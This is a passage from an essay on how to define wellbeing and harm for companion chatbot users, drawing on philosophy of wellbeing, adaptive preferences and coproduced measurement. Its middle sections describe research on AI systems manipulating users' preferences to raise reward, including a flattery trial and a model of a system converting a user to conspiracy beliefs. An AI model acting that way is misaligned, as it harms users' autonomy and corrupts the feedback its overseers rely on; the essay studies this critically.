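If wellbeing is pleasure and the absence of pain, the baseline is where the two balance. Societies have little influence on whether toothache hurts, though they affect what people enjoy and how readily they admit to being miserable. On this theory, Owen is doing well as long as his evenings are pleasant, and the chatbot has harmed him only if he would have enjoyed running more. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging wellbeing by how someone feels in the moment, because people get used to pleasures and short-term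 gains may fade. A hedonist can agree and add up Owen's pleasure over ten years instead of one evening.

The philosopher Robert Nozick posed a harder problem for hedonism. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and he expected most of us to refuse it. Part of what Owen enjoys is the sense that someone is glad to hear from him. If nobody is, a hedonist can't say his evenings are worse for it unless he finds out and minds.

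Desire theories use the person's own wants as the baseline. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, on these theories, something contributes to your wellbeing if and only if you desire it. This appeals to developers who don't want to tell users how to live, and it seems to need no social standard, although people learn much of what they want from those around them. Owen is doing well by his June desires but badly by his January ones. People also want things that do them no good, such as another slice of pie. A common solution is to ask what an idealised, fully informed version of the person would advise them to want. That may be an improvement, but it makes a hypothetical person's advice the baseline.

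Objective lists usually include close relationships, knowledge, achievement and autonomy. *AI Wellbeing* notes that an item on the list can be good for you even if it leaves you "utterly cold". On this view, Owen lacks something important, however content he is. To apply a list we need a baseline for each item, such as how much friendship is enough, and societies differ more about the amounts than about the items. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) cites international surveys in which people in nearly every culture studied valued happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. This is good evidence that the list isn't one society's invention, but weaker evidence that Owen needs every item, since people can value friendship in general and still choose to live alone. A perfectionist would reach much the same verdict as the list, but would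 focus more on Owen's capacities, such as whether he still has the courage to call an old friend.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge wellbeing by *capabilities*, meaning what a person is really able to do and be. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person fasting could choose to eat. By this standard, spending every evening with a chatbot does not make Owen worse off as long as he could still do otherwise. He is worse off if his friends have stopped answering him, or if he can no longer talk easily to people who interrupt.

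The baseline is then a minimum level of real opportunity. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including affiliation with other people, play and practical reason, and wants governments to guarantee a threshold level of each. Sen prefers to leave the list to public discussion. Both can explain how a standard may vary between societies without being merely local. Sen borrows an example from Adam Smith, who observed that a labourer of his day needed a linen shirt to appear in public without shame, although the ancient Greeks and Romans did without linen. The capability was the same in both periods but required different clothing. Similarly, keeping a friendship may take a weekly visit in one place and a few messages a month in another.

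*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies the approach to AI. An AI system acting for someone could pursue the objective they stated while gradually reducing their ability to revise it. The paper's tests are therefore whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can change their aims, and help govern the system. Owen could pass most of these tests and still fail the one about changing his aims, which is the hardest to check from outside.

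### Preferences that adjust to circumstances

Wants and satisfaction are unreliable evidence of wellbeing when people have adjusted them to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster modeled this adjustment on the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguishes the fox's change, which happens without his choosing or noticing it, from the deliberate effort of someone who trains himself to want less.

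Sen found the same pattern among people who had been poor or subordinate for a long time. He discussed a health survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine, in which almost half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent and hardly any of the widows did. The widows had probably learned to expect less and complain less, and Sen did not conclude that they were healthier. Nussbaum treats such cases as a reason to judge a society by a list of capabilities instead of by how satisfied its members are.

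This argument can easily be used to dismiss what poor or lonely people say about their own lives. The philosopher Serene Khader objects to treating people with adaptive preferences as if they could not think for themselves. What looks like resignation is often a sensible choice among bad options. She would question a preference only if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that are bad for flourishing, and they might well give it up after reflection and in better conditions. Outsiders often misjudge these things, so she recommends working them out with the person.

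Owen's loss of interest in his friends might meet Khader's conditions, since he formed it alone in the months after a divorce. But if asked, he might explain that they were really his wife's friends and he never much liked them. Ruth's chatbot romance is unlikely to meet the conditions, since she has friends and could presumably look for a partner if she wanted one. Preferring a chatbot to the available men is unusual, but so far nothing suggests she settled for it because she had no choice.

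### A product that shapes its own reviews

The widows in the Bengal famine had low expectations, but nobody had adjusted the famine to stop them complaining. A chatbot's developer may do something close to that. It trains the system on users' reactions, earns money when they return, and may then cite their satisfaction as proof that the product is good for them. If the chatbot makes other people seem tiresome, its ratings could rise for that reason.

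There is some evidence that this happens. Ruan and colleagues describe a trial by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), who assigned people for three weeks to chatbots that agreed with and flattered them to different degrees. Those with the more sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with face-to-face company and more likely to return to the chatbot. The main comparison was with a neutral chatbot, so the trial is better evidence about flattery than about chatbots in general. The trial was also short compared with Owen's five months.

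*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) sets out the problem formally. Computer scientists often describe an AI system's task as a *Markov decision process*, in which the system observes a situation, acts, and receives a reward calculated by a fixed rule, called the reward function. In the paper's version, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers whatever affects how they evaluate the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The same action can therefore have different values depending on the person's state, and the system's actions can change that state.

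In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob in his natural state gives 10 points to doing nothing and −100 to the conspiracy content. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives it 100 points and gives −100 to doing nothing. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. Over three days, starting with natural Bob, the totals are:

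| Who evaluates the three days | Do nothing every day | Show conspiracy content every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is on each day | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

If we judge each day by Bob's preferences on that day, the system should convert him, because two days of enthusiasm outweigh one day of disgust. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to using this standard. They also prove a result for simple cases where a user can change from one set of preferences to another but not back. A system maximising day-by-day satisfaction will have an incentive to cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the average reward available afterwards is sufficiently higher than the best available without the change. Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help, because a system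 that considers only the next click may choose clickbait, even if users later stop trusting it.

The case for the *final* standard is that people are often better judges of an experience afterwards. But it gives the system the strongest incentive to manipulate the user, because the objections of earlier Bobs don't count. Converting him would increase the system's reward even if the whole interaction lasted one day. Carroll and colleagues compare this standard to the usual method of training language models on human feedback, in which people rate answers after reading them. A model trained this way can get better ratings by flattering the raters.

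The *initial* standard protects Bob if he starts out in his natural state. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under this standard is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers by chance. A therapy chatbot that followed a new patient's initial preferences could encourage the unhealthy habits of thought that he was about to question. The initial standard can also lead a system to change the preferences it is trying to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet although it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition gets him writing, he comes to hate being a poet, and the assistant keeps him writing because that is what he originally wanted.

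*Idealised* preferences, meaning what Bob would want if he were better informed and thinking clearly, seem to avoid both problems. But Carroll and colleagues quote the philosopher Richard Brandt, whose ideal judge is informed, imaginative, impartial, calm and "otherwise normal", which brings back the baseline we were trying to do without. We also can't put Bob in this state and ask him, and inferring his ideal preferences from his behaviour would require separating them from his mistakes, which other researchers have shown to be impossible in general. Even if we knew his ideal preferences, a system that satisfied them could still push the real Bob further from his ideal self, as the assistant did with the poet.

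### Standards that limit influence

Carroll and colleagues also consider the preferences that a person would have developed without the AI. This applies the counterfactual baseline from the last section to what Owen wants instead of how well he is doing. It doesn't hold him to the preferences he had in January. But it leaves out any improvement the AI might bring, and people's preferences can also get worse without an AI. For example, Owen might have decided by June that all his friends had betrayed him even if he had never used the chatbot.

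Their most cautious proposal lets the system act only if every version of the person it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as doing nothing. This protects everybody Bob might become, but in his case only doing nothing passes the test. A tutor or therapist bound by the same rule could do little for anyone who might later disagree with the teaching or treatment.

No formula of this kind can give the right answer in every case, as another of their examples shows. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. She resents the nudge until she is moving, then welcomes it. Her case has the same numbers as Bob's, yet many of us would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. A rule based only on the preferences and their scores must treat the two alike. We could add more information, such as the fact that the conspiracy theories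 are false, but someone has to decide which information matters.

Later work has concentrated on how preferences change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, and argues that we need to know how a change happened to tell which kind it is. Owen's June preference deserves respect if he thought about his friends and concluded that he likes a quiet life, but much less if months of flattery made ordinary conversation seem dull. Ignoring all change isn't safe either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system strongly tied to people's past preferences becomes steadily less suited to a changing society.

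Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, replace the search for the right version of the user with limits on how a system may change people. They propose five:

- The system should not set a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values against one another.
- The person should endorse the course of events when looking back at the end.
- Their preferences should not drift too far from the path they would have taken under some baseline policy, either at any one time or in total.
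- Their factual beliefs should not become less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The rule about beliefs separates Bob from Diana, provided that the conspiracy theories are false and the trainer tells no lies. It doesn't help with Owen, who may have no false beliefs about his chatbot or his friends. The rule about looking back doesn't help either, because it relies on the final self's judgment, and a thoroughly manipulated person would endorse everything. Owen's case therefore depends on the limit on drift.

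That limit requires a baseline, and Kanwal and Tran accept that the right one depends on context. It might be minimal intervention or, in education, the influence a human tutor would have. They also admit that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. A chatbot would be right to encourage a frightened wife to want more for herself, even though this would exceed a strict limit on drift.

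If a company asks Owen in June whether the chatbot has been good for him, his answer is evidence, but the chatbot may have influenced it. The company could also compare that answer with what he said he wanted in January, and ask him again after a few weeks without the chatbot. Those answers aren't neutral either, since he was miserable in January and might miss the chatbot during the break. The choice among the three matters less if they agree, but if they don't, a report that gives only the June answer is misleading.

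### Different purposes, different standards

So far we have looked for a single standard of wellbeing, but there may not be one. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova defends *contextualism*, the view that "wellbeing" can properly mean different things in different situations. A stranger who helps a man up after a cycling accident and asks if he is all right wants to know whether he can stand. An old friend who asks the same thing over dinner wants to know how his life is going. He could truthfully answer yes to the stranger and no to the friend.

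A chatbot's protocol for users in crisis can reasonably focus on suffering and immediate danger. A company deciding whether to redesign an AI companion also needs to know about users' capabilities, because a user who feels fine tonight may be losing the ability to live any other way. When Owen chooses between two apps, his own informed wants should carry the most weight. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests a similar approach, calling for advice from experts in each area of use and designs that draw on people's lived experience.

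Under contextualism, a purpose gives reasons for choosing one standard over another, so the choice isn't arbitrary. But a company that advertises a companion as a cure for loneliness could choose to measure users' mood five minutes after each session, and defend this as the meaning of wellbeing in its context. A fair test would use the meaning that the advertisement led people to expect. Contextualists also need a way to decide between conflicting purposes, as when the reply that would calm Owen tonight would also make him less likely to ring anyone tomorrow.

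### Positive Alignment and the user as author

Two proposals from 2026 would have developers aim for flourishing, a broad term for a life going well in many respects, instead of only avoiding harm. One is *Positive Alignment*, by Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare existing safety work to a psychology that studied only illness, and argue that a model can satisfy every safety rule and still subtly harm users over years. They decline to choose between the four families of theories and want flourishing to be "user-authored", so that individuals and communities decide what the system should help them become.

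Their baseline is therefore the user's own higher-order goals, meaning the desires the user would like to act on. They answer the charge of paternalism, or steering people for their own good without their agreement, by distinguishing guidance the user has agreed to from decisions imposed by experts. A client who hires a lawyer, for example, wants better judgment than her own but still makes the final decision. Anderson and colleagues similarly want providers to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. In this mode, the user would choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks with her or challenges her. The assistant would have to justify any disagreement, and she could overrule it.

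This is a good answer to the common complaint that a machine is bossing people about, but it is less helpful when the user changes. Suppose Owen tells the chatbot in January to push him towards his friends even if he resists, and in June tells it to stop. If he can overrule his earlier instruction, his current preferences govern after all, and if he can't, his January preferences still govern him in June. Carroll and colleagues open their paper with the same difficulty, in which Alice asks her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food and later orders some. The chatbot might reasonably remind Owen of his earlier request, wait a day, and then obey, but this is a compromise between his earlier and current preferences.

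Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that preferences are unstable and that other people help form them. They want studies that follow users over time to see whether an AI system supports their growth or makes them dependent. For quicker signs, they suggest measuring changes in a person's sense of autonomy, competence and connection with others, and testing whether she can later do a task without help. These measures are sensible, but they come from a view of the good life in which independence matters a great deal, so someone who is happy to let the chatbot do the task would score badly.

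Developers also make many of the choices before the user arrives. Laukkonen and colleagues propose selecting training data that favours considerate conversation and ethical traditions from many cultures. Developers who did this would influence what the model treats as reasonable before Owen described his goals. They could be open about those choices and let users pick between models, but Owen can't shape the model from the beginning.

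### Flourishing as a score

Ruan and colleagues would measure flourishing directly and use it as a main test of whether AI is succeeding. They list six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. They would combine surveys with other records, such as sickness absence and how often people see one another. Their *return on flourishing* divides the change in flourishing by the resources spent:

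RoF = (F after − F before) ÷ cost

The measure is described as counterfactual, but its formula compares wellbeing before and after use. If Owen spent £50 on his chatbot and rose from 5 to 6, the return is 0.02 points per pound. Compared with the 7 he would have reached without it, the return is −0.02. The formula counts any recovery he would have made anyway as a benefit of the product.

The result also depends on how we weight the dimensions. Suppose Marta's emotional score rises from 5 to 8 after she starts using her chatbot, her relational score falls from 7 to 5 because the card games ended, and nothing else changes. With equal weights, her flourishing rises by about 0.17. If relationships have a weight of 0.3 and emotions 0.1, it falls by 0.3. Ruan and colleagues want safeguards so that a gain in one dimension can't hide a serious loss in another. They mention an existing benchmark for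 AI models' answers that uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root and so penalises uneven results. Marta's geometric mean would still rise, because 8 × 5 is more than 5 × 7. Someone would have to limit how far the relational score may fall to protect her card games.

The influence problem returns if developers train systems to raise the score. Ruan and colleagues propose adding flourishing to the objectives that AI systems optimise, but say their measure isn't ready to be used as a reward on its own. Part of the score would come from people's answers about loneliness and satisfaction with their relationships. A system could improve Owen's answers by helping him find friends or by making him stop wanting any. Records of how often he sees people would show which had happened, but scoring people on those records would also lower the score of someone who has always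 preferred to be alone.

Ruan and colleagues say that the framework needs to be specified democratically, with weights that represent a society's preferences. Unlike user authorship, this responds to paternalism by making the standard answerable to the public instead of to each user. It would stop a company from choosing whichever weights make its product look good. But majorities can be paternalistic too. A public asked in 1952 to define relational and spiritual wellbeing might well have scored gay men low on both, regardless of what those men said about their own lives. Individual consent would protect Ruth from a majority that disapproves of her romance, but it protects Owen less well because the chatbot may have changed what he is willing to consent to.

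## Justifying a standard and deciding who sets it

Every standard we might apply to Owen or Ruth has a social history. Users, developers and the public all learned from other people what friendship is and how much of it a person needs. This doesn't make a standard arbitrary, because there may be good reasons to prefer it to others. But somebody has to give those reasons, and we also learn from other people what counts as a good reason.

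Suppose a company drafts a rule that a companion chatbot harms an adult user if it leaves them with fewer close relationships than they would otherwise have had. Unlike most definitions now in use, the rule includes an explicit comparison. A critic points out that its writers grew up among people who valued friendship, and asks why that should matter to Ruth, who is happy with her chatbot. Philosophers and lawyers have developed at least five answers that could help the company.

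### A small core of bads

Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. They can limit this claim to a few bads, such as agony and early death, without extending it to things like card games. People don't need a particular upbringing to object to the pain of a kidney stone. On this view, a society that considered agony harmless would be mistaken, and at least part of a definition of harm is correct everywhere.

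The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks realists assume what they ought to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes this as an objection about authority. Even if it is a fact that deception is wrong, we can ask how that fact obliges anyone to stop deceiving people. A developer might similarly grant that Leon's terror is bad for Leon, and ask why that gives them a reason to do anything.

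A realist can reply that a company defining harm has already decided to avoid harming people. It needs to know what is bad for its users, but it can let philosophers debate why anyone should care. T. M. Scanlon, a philosopher who accepts basic truths about reasons, adds that sound reasoning about such truths is the only guarantee they need. He compares them with mathematics, where we can check a proof without first deciding what kind of thing a number is.

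The core covers too little. It explains why a chatbot must not encourage suicide, but it doesn't help us decide how many friends Owen needs. Even early death is less simple than agony. Dying young is bad mainly because of the life it takes away, so we have to judge what that life would have been worth. For someone who is dying in agony, preventing agony and preventing early death can require different choices.

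### Fitting principles to cases

John Rawls described a method called *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We start with judgments about particular cases, preferably ones we make calmly and without a stake in the outcome, and look for principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, we revise whichever we have less reason to keep, and we continue until the principles and judgments fit together. Norman Daniels later argued for a wide version, in which the principles also have to fit our background theories, including what we know about psychology and society.

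If a chatbot helps a woman see that her husband's violence isn't her fault, and she leaves him, the company's draft rule counts this as harm because she has one fewer close relationship. We are much surer that she wasn't harmed than that the rule is right, so the rule should change, perhaps to cover only relationships that are good for the user. Ruth's case is harder. Without her chatbot she might have found a human partner, so the revised rule may still count her as harmed. We could accept that result, or revise the rule again to protect only relationships that the user wants. If most people in Ruth's position came to regret their choice after five years, we would have a reason to prefer the stricter rule.

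Beliefs can fit together and still be wrong. An American psychiatrist in 1952 could have found that the theory that homosexuality was a disturbance fit both the disturbed patients he saw and the opinions of nearly everyone he respected. Scanlon accepts that reflective equilibrium has to start from judgments about what matters, so it can't produce a justification without them.

But the psychiatrist's equilibrium depended on missing evidence. He hadn't met gay men who were content, and nobody had yet given them the tests that Evelyn Hooker used. Daniels's wide version gives people a reason to look for such evidence, though they may not look very hard. Two careful people may also reach different principles. The method can show that a revised rule is better than an earlier draft, but it can't prove that the rule needs no further revision.

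### What agency requires

Metaethical constructivists try to avoid both the realist's independent moral facts and the view that anything goes. They hold that truths about what we ought to do depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. Korsgaard has the most ambitious version, which we can set out in four steps:

1. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
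2. They answer by drawing on *practical identities*, descriptions under which they value themselves. Camille, in the encyclopedia's example, values herself as an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover.
3. These identities guide her only because she endorses them on reflection, so in valuing them she also values her capacity to reflect and choose. Korsgaard calls this capacity *humanity*.
4. Other people have the same capacity, so she must value it in them as well, or be inconsistent.

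The standard therefore comes from what it is to be an agent, just as the standard that a house should give shelter comes from what it is to be a house. *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons* (2018) explains that such theories are attractive because they would provide norms that apply to everyone without relying on irreducible moral truths or on psychological traits that vary from person to person.

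If Korsgaard is right, a chatbot harms any user, in any culture, when it wears down their ability to question what they want. By this standard, a system that deceived Owen about his friends to keep him talking would harm him even if he never minded, though the standard would not specify how many friends he should have.

Sharon Street doubts that reflection commits us to so much. In her view, what a person has reason to do depends on the values they happen to start with. She accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula could value other people's suffering above everything, and that he would then have reason to torture them. A standard of harm would then be true only from some practical point of view. From Ruth's point of view, her romance does her no harm. Street denies that this makes our values flimsy, since love is also contingent and we still find it compelling. Michael Bratman answers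 by distinguishing love's power to move us from its authority over us.

Both views have weaknesses that matter for chatbots. Korsgaard's critics say that a condition of something's value need not itself be valuable. Camille could not value painting without oxygen, but she doesn't have to value oxygen for its own sake. Korsgaard replies that some principles are part of activities we are already engaged in, so anyone who asks what she has reason to do has already accepted them. This reply is better at showing why Camille must value her own capacity to reflect than why she must value other people's. Street's critics say she cannot easily explain how a person's values improve over time. We need that explanation to judge whether Owen's values improved between January, when he wanted to see his friends, and June, when he doesn't. James Lenman, whose approach is close to Street's, requires people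 to reconcile their commitments over time and to deliberate with others, and he thinks this rules out torture for fun.

A company can decide many cases without settling the dispute. Few of its users resemble Caligula, and almost anyone who values something has reason to want to be able to notice mistakes about it. So Street's theory and Korsgaard's both support protecting Owen's ability to reconsider, although Street would have to make an exception for a user who didn't care about that ability.

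### Definitions chosen for a purpose

In a 2000 paper on gender and race, Sally Haslanger asked what we want these concepts for and which definitions would best serve that purpose. She calls such definitions *ameliorative*. Her purpose was to fight injustice, so she defined women as people whom a society subordinates because it takes their bodies as evidence of a female role in reproduction. She did not claim that this is what most people mean by the word. A more ordinary example is the T-score for osteoporosis, whose comparison group doctors chose in order to predict fractures.

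Asking what the company's rule is for improves that rule too. If it only determines when the chatbot suggests ringing a friend, a rough count of relationships may be good enough, because a mistaken suggestion wastes only a few seconds of the user's time. If a court will use the rule to decide whether Marta can recover damages, the court needs much better evidence of what she lost and why.

Someone has to choose the purpose that a definition of harm serves. A company might want to keep its complaint figures low, and a definition that counted only hospital admissions would help it do that. Haslanger's method doesn't by itself rule this out. Her defenders can answer that purposes also need reasons, and that a company could hardly justify this purpose to its users. Stating the purpose also makes a definition easier to criticise. Katharine Jenkins, who shares Haslanger's aims, objected in 2016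 that Haslanger's definition of woman leaves out trans women whom other people do not treat as women. Because Haslanger had stated her aims, Jenkins could argue that the definition failed to meet them.

### Agreement without a shared theory

People often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such cases *incompletely theorised agreements* and argued that courts and legislatures depend on them. China's rule that a companion service must let a user leave is a good candidate for this kind of agreement. A hedonist can support it because being held back is unpleasant, a follower of Korsgaard because the choice is the user's, and a traditionalist because the user has duties to family.

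Rawls similarly hoped to resolve political disputes on terms that people could accept as equals, because he thought that parties who each claim to know the moral truth end up accusing one another of blindness to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes his test, in which citizens agree on principles without knowing who they are or what they deeply care about. A designer could ask what rule she would accept if she might turn out to be Ruth, Marta or Leon.

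People with different theories can also agree on something dreadful. In 1952, many American clergymen considered homosexuality a sin, legislators had made it a crime and psychiatrists listed it as a disorder. The best reply is that this agreement excluded the people it condemned. Agreement is better evidence when the people subject to the verdict took part and could have refused. Even then, agreement tends to be missing in cases like Ruth's, where people disagree about the verdict as well as the theory.

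So the company still has to decide whom to ask. That choice affects which judgments go into a reflective equilibrium, whose purpose an ameliorative definition serves, and whose agreement counts.

### Who could set the standard

Five groups have some claim to decide, and each has a characteristic weakness.

| Group | What they know or can do | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Recognise illness and know how it usually develops | They mainly see people who seek help |
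| Users | Know what they want and what the conversations are like | The product may have shaped their answers |
| People who carry the diagnosis | Know what the condition and its label are like to live with | Their experiences differ, and someone in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it |
| Developers | Know the system and can change it quickly | They may profit from a lenient limit |
| Legislatures | Can bind every company and must answer to voters | They work slowly, and the majority may dislike the people concerned |

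Companies could easily treat users and people with a diagnosis as one group. Ruth uses a chatbot and has no diagnosis, while someone with a long history of psychosis may never have used one. A panel of satisfied customers would probably include Ruth and miss Leon. It would be better to ask Leon after he has recovered, when he can describe how the chatbot's agreement affected him and what it was like to have a doctor contradict the chatbot.

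The clinicians' authority depends on the question. They are the right people to ask whether Leon is ill, although clinicians sometimes disagree even about urgent cases, as OpenAI found when it had them assess its models' replies. A psychiatrist has no more authority than Ruth's sister on whether a chatbot romance is a good way to spend one's forties. Legislatures are better placed to set limits that every company must respect, such as a duty to respond to suicidal messages, because a company that acted alone might lose customers to a less strict rival. Users can reasonably set their own goals within those limits.

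### The case for coproduction

*Democratising Measurement* (Alexandrova and Fabian, 2022) argues that none of these groups should define wellbeing alone. The argument begins with *thick concepts*, which both describe and evaluate. Calling someone "well", for example, reports something about her and also approves of it. Researchers can deal with such a concept in three ways. They can turn it into a technical term, so that "wellbeing" just means a score on a certain questionnaire. They can make the value judgment themselves and defend it. Or they can make that judgment through a legitimate political process that includes the people it will affect.

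Researchers can use a technical term in theoretical work that nobody is about to apply, and they can rely on their own judgment when a finding holds on any definition. Alexandrova and Fabian think both approaches are irresponsible when research is closer to policy, because other people will use the researchers' word in its everyday sense, and no definition of wellbeing is so clearly the best that experts may impose it. Their example is British research that identified mental illness as the strongest influence on life satisfaction and recommended more cognitive behavioural therapy. Such advice can lead to coercion if a government makes therapy a condition of unemployment benefit.

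They also criticise relying on life-satisfaction surveys, a shortcut that will tempt technology companies. Some economists call these surveys democratic because respondents apply their own criteria, but nobody asked the respondents whether this was the right question or whether a scale from 1 to 10 could express their answer. A chatbot that asks Owen to give his evening a star rating has the same defect.

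In *coproduction*, service users, researchers and service providers share the power to define the concept and the responsibility for the result. Users know the circumstances from experience, researchers know the theories and statistics, and providers know what is practical. Together they have to decide what the concept covers, connect it to a scale, and write the procedure for collecting answers. All three may contribute to every task, though users will probably have most to offer on what the concept covers, and researchers on the scale.

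Alexandrova and Fabian tried this with Turn2us, a British charity for people in financial hardship, which wanted a definition of "thriving" to help it judge its own work. They began with a survey that drew 1,550 responses. They then formed a working group with equal numbers of people who had experienced sudden financial insecurity, charity staff and academics. Its members conducted 23 interviews with one another. The academics identified common themes, and the whole group debated them until it agreed on a preliminary theory. Another 12 people with experience of hardship examined the draft at a workshop, and the organisers then sent the final report back to the charity's newsletter readers for endorsement. The charity paid participants the hourly equivalent of the London living wage, and the group adopted rules to stop anyone from dominating.

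The charity needed its own measure because questionnaires based on capabilities were too long for someone desperate for money, and answers about subjective wellbeing barely changed when the charity helped people. In the first survey, respondents put a sense of meaning and purpose first and gave low importance to being in a good mood. Lonely chatbot users might answer differently, but a company that measures their mood after each session should check whether they do.

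This is good evidence that coproduction is possible, but much weaker evidence that it gives better measures, because nobody compared the result with one that experts had made alone. When Alexandrova and Fabian wrote, the group had a theory of thriving but no validated scale. Only 17 people answered the final survey, so the endorsement is limited.

They also acknowledge that consultation can become a box-ticking exercise, or public relations for an organisation that has already decided, and that opening technical work to everyone may produce a scale with poor statistical properties. They are prepared to accept some loss of statistical quality, because the usual practice lets statisticians drop a question that patients consider crucial to their lives. That seems reasonable as long as somebody first finds out why the question performed badly, since keeping a question that respondents understood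 in four different ways would not help patients.

### Adapting a general list to a local setting

Alexandrova and Fabian concede that coproduction may not suit large and varied populations. A chatbot company may have users in a hundred countries, so it can't bring them together in a workshop as easily as a charity can with its clients. One alternative is to start with a general taxonomy of harms and let people in each setting rework it. *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* (Kennedy and Vargas Campos, 2024) takes this idea from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied how communities adopt human rights. In *vernacularisation*, the community itself takes up the principles it finds useful and restates them in terms of its own norms, whereas in *translation*, specialists look for local equivalents of a fixed list.

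Kennedy and Vargas Campos use misinformation in schools as their worked example. General taxonomies define this harm as false or misleading information that gives people false beliefs. Kennedy and Vargas Campos argue that schools differ from the rest of society because pupils need room to make mistakes, their learning depends on close relationships with teachers and classmates, and education aims to change people. In a school, misinformation therefore also damages trust in teaching and deprives pupils of a chance to develop. Teachers may also be blamed when pupils do badly because of a faulty system, a harm that someone using only the general taxonomies would miss.

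The example shows what a local list might contain, but it draws on educational theory, not on a process in an actual school. Some parents would dispute its claim that education exists to transform society, since they mostly want their children to pass exams. The approach also takes time and money, and communities that researchers have treated badly may refuse to take part.

Even so, local knowledge could improve a definition of harm from companion chatbots. General lists of harms tend to include emotional dependence. Care home residents already depend on other people for meals, and might worry more that managers would cut staff hours or relatives would visit less often once residents had a chatbot to talk to. The company would need to ask different questions when applying its rule about close relationships in a care home.

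### The regress

Choosing the participants already requires a standard. Alexandrova and Fabian define stakeholders as those whom a project could foreseeably benefit or harm. That works for a study of poverty, but it becomes circular when the project is to define harm. Marta's two neighbours also lost their card game. They belong on the panel if losing company is a harm, but the panel is supposed to decide whether it is. *Starting Points* reports the general form of this objection, that constructivism cannot avoid arbitrariness without a foundation that nobody constructed. Scanlon similarly objects to theories that try to derive all reasons from a procedure, because following the procedure already takes some reasons for granted.

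We can partly solve this by admitting people on weaker grounds than we need for the final definition. The panel could hear anyone who can explain how the rule might affect them. Excluding the neighbours might make the definition wrong, while hearing them would take only an afternoon, even if they turn out not to have been harmed.

A panel can also correct its own membership. The philosopher Onora O'Neill accepts that only reasoning can check reason, but she doesn't think this is viciously circular, because free and critical debate can expose assumptions that others can't share. Turn2us used its workshop to include people missing from its working group, such as younger people and recent migrants. But its recruitment rules show how norms can enter unnoticed. The charity invited people from a list of volunteers and could remove those who had been dismissive or domineering. This is a sensible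 rule for a meeting, but a similar one would have kept out the activists who got a hearing on homosexuality by disrupting psychiatrists' conferences.

The critics are right that one norm remains, namely that people who will be judged under a rule deserve to be heard. No procedure can justify this norm to someone who rejects all procedures, but it isn't arbitrary. People know things about their own lives that others don't, and the history of psychiatric diagnosis shows how badly experts can go wrong when they hear only from patients.

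### When the majority disapproves

A panel that includes Ruth can still outvote her. If American psychiatrists had voted the other way in their 1974 referendum, homosexuality might have become a diagnosis again without any change in gay men's health.

Giving every affected group a veto would avoid this, but it would have serious drawbacks. While he was ill, Leon would have vetoed any definition that covered him. Companies could also fill the users' seats with enthusiastic customers and block whatever they disliked.

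A better safeguard is to treat rules for products differently from classifications of people. A majority can require every chatbot to let its users leave without implying anything about Ruth. To call her attachment a pathology, the majority should have to show that something is wrong apart from its own disapproval. Evidence that she had lost an ability she needs would count, as would evidence that the romance defeated aims she still holds after thinking about them. Distress would count for less if other people's contempt caused it. Samuel Cartwright could not have met this requirement when he classified running away from slavery as a disease, drapetomania, because running away defeated only the slaveholder's plans.

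### Writing the justification down

Outvoted members can at least make the majority answer their objections, and later readers can judge the answer, but only if someone keeps a record. *Justificatory explanations in machine learning* (Casacuberta, Guersenzvaig and Moyano-Fernández, 2022) proposes a short document for this purpose. It sets out how a team understands the key concepts behind its system, how that understanding affected its design decisions, and the team's reasons for them.

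They illustrate the proposal with an app that tracks snoring. A team that shares Boorse's view of health would compare the user's snoring and pauses in breathing with normal levels. A team that defines health by what people are able to do might care more about housing, diet and the chance to exercise, and might decide that snoring was the wrong thing to track. Nobody could discover this difference by inspecting the code or by reading that the app's purpose is "to improve health".

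Casacuberta and colleagues argue that developers don't need to be philosophers to write the document, since they would only be recording ideas that already guide their work. It could be a section of the technical documentation or part of the *model cards* that some developers publish to describe a model's intended uses and performance.

A definition of harm needs a few more entries, because other people will have to live with it. For a revised version of the rule about relationships, the company might write:

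| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide when the chatbot suggests contacting someone, and not to diagnose users |
| Comparison | How similar adults fare without the chatbot, estimated from a trial |
| Standard | Loss of relationships that the user valued at sign-up or values now |
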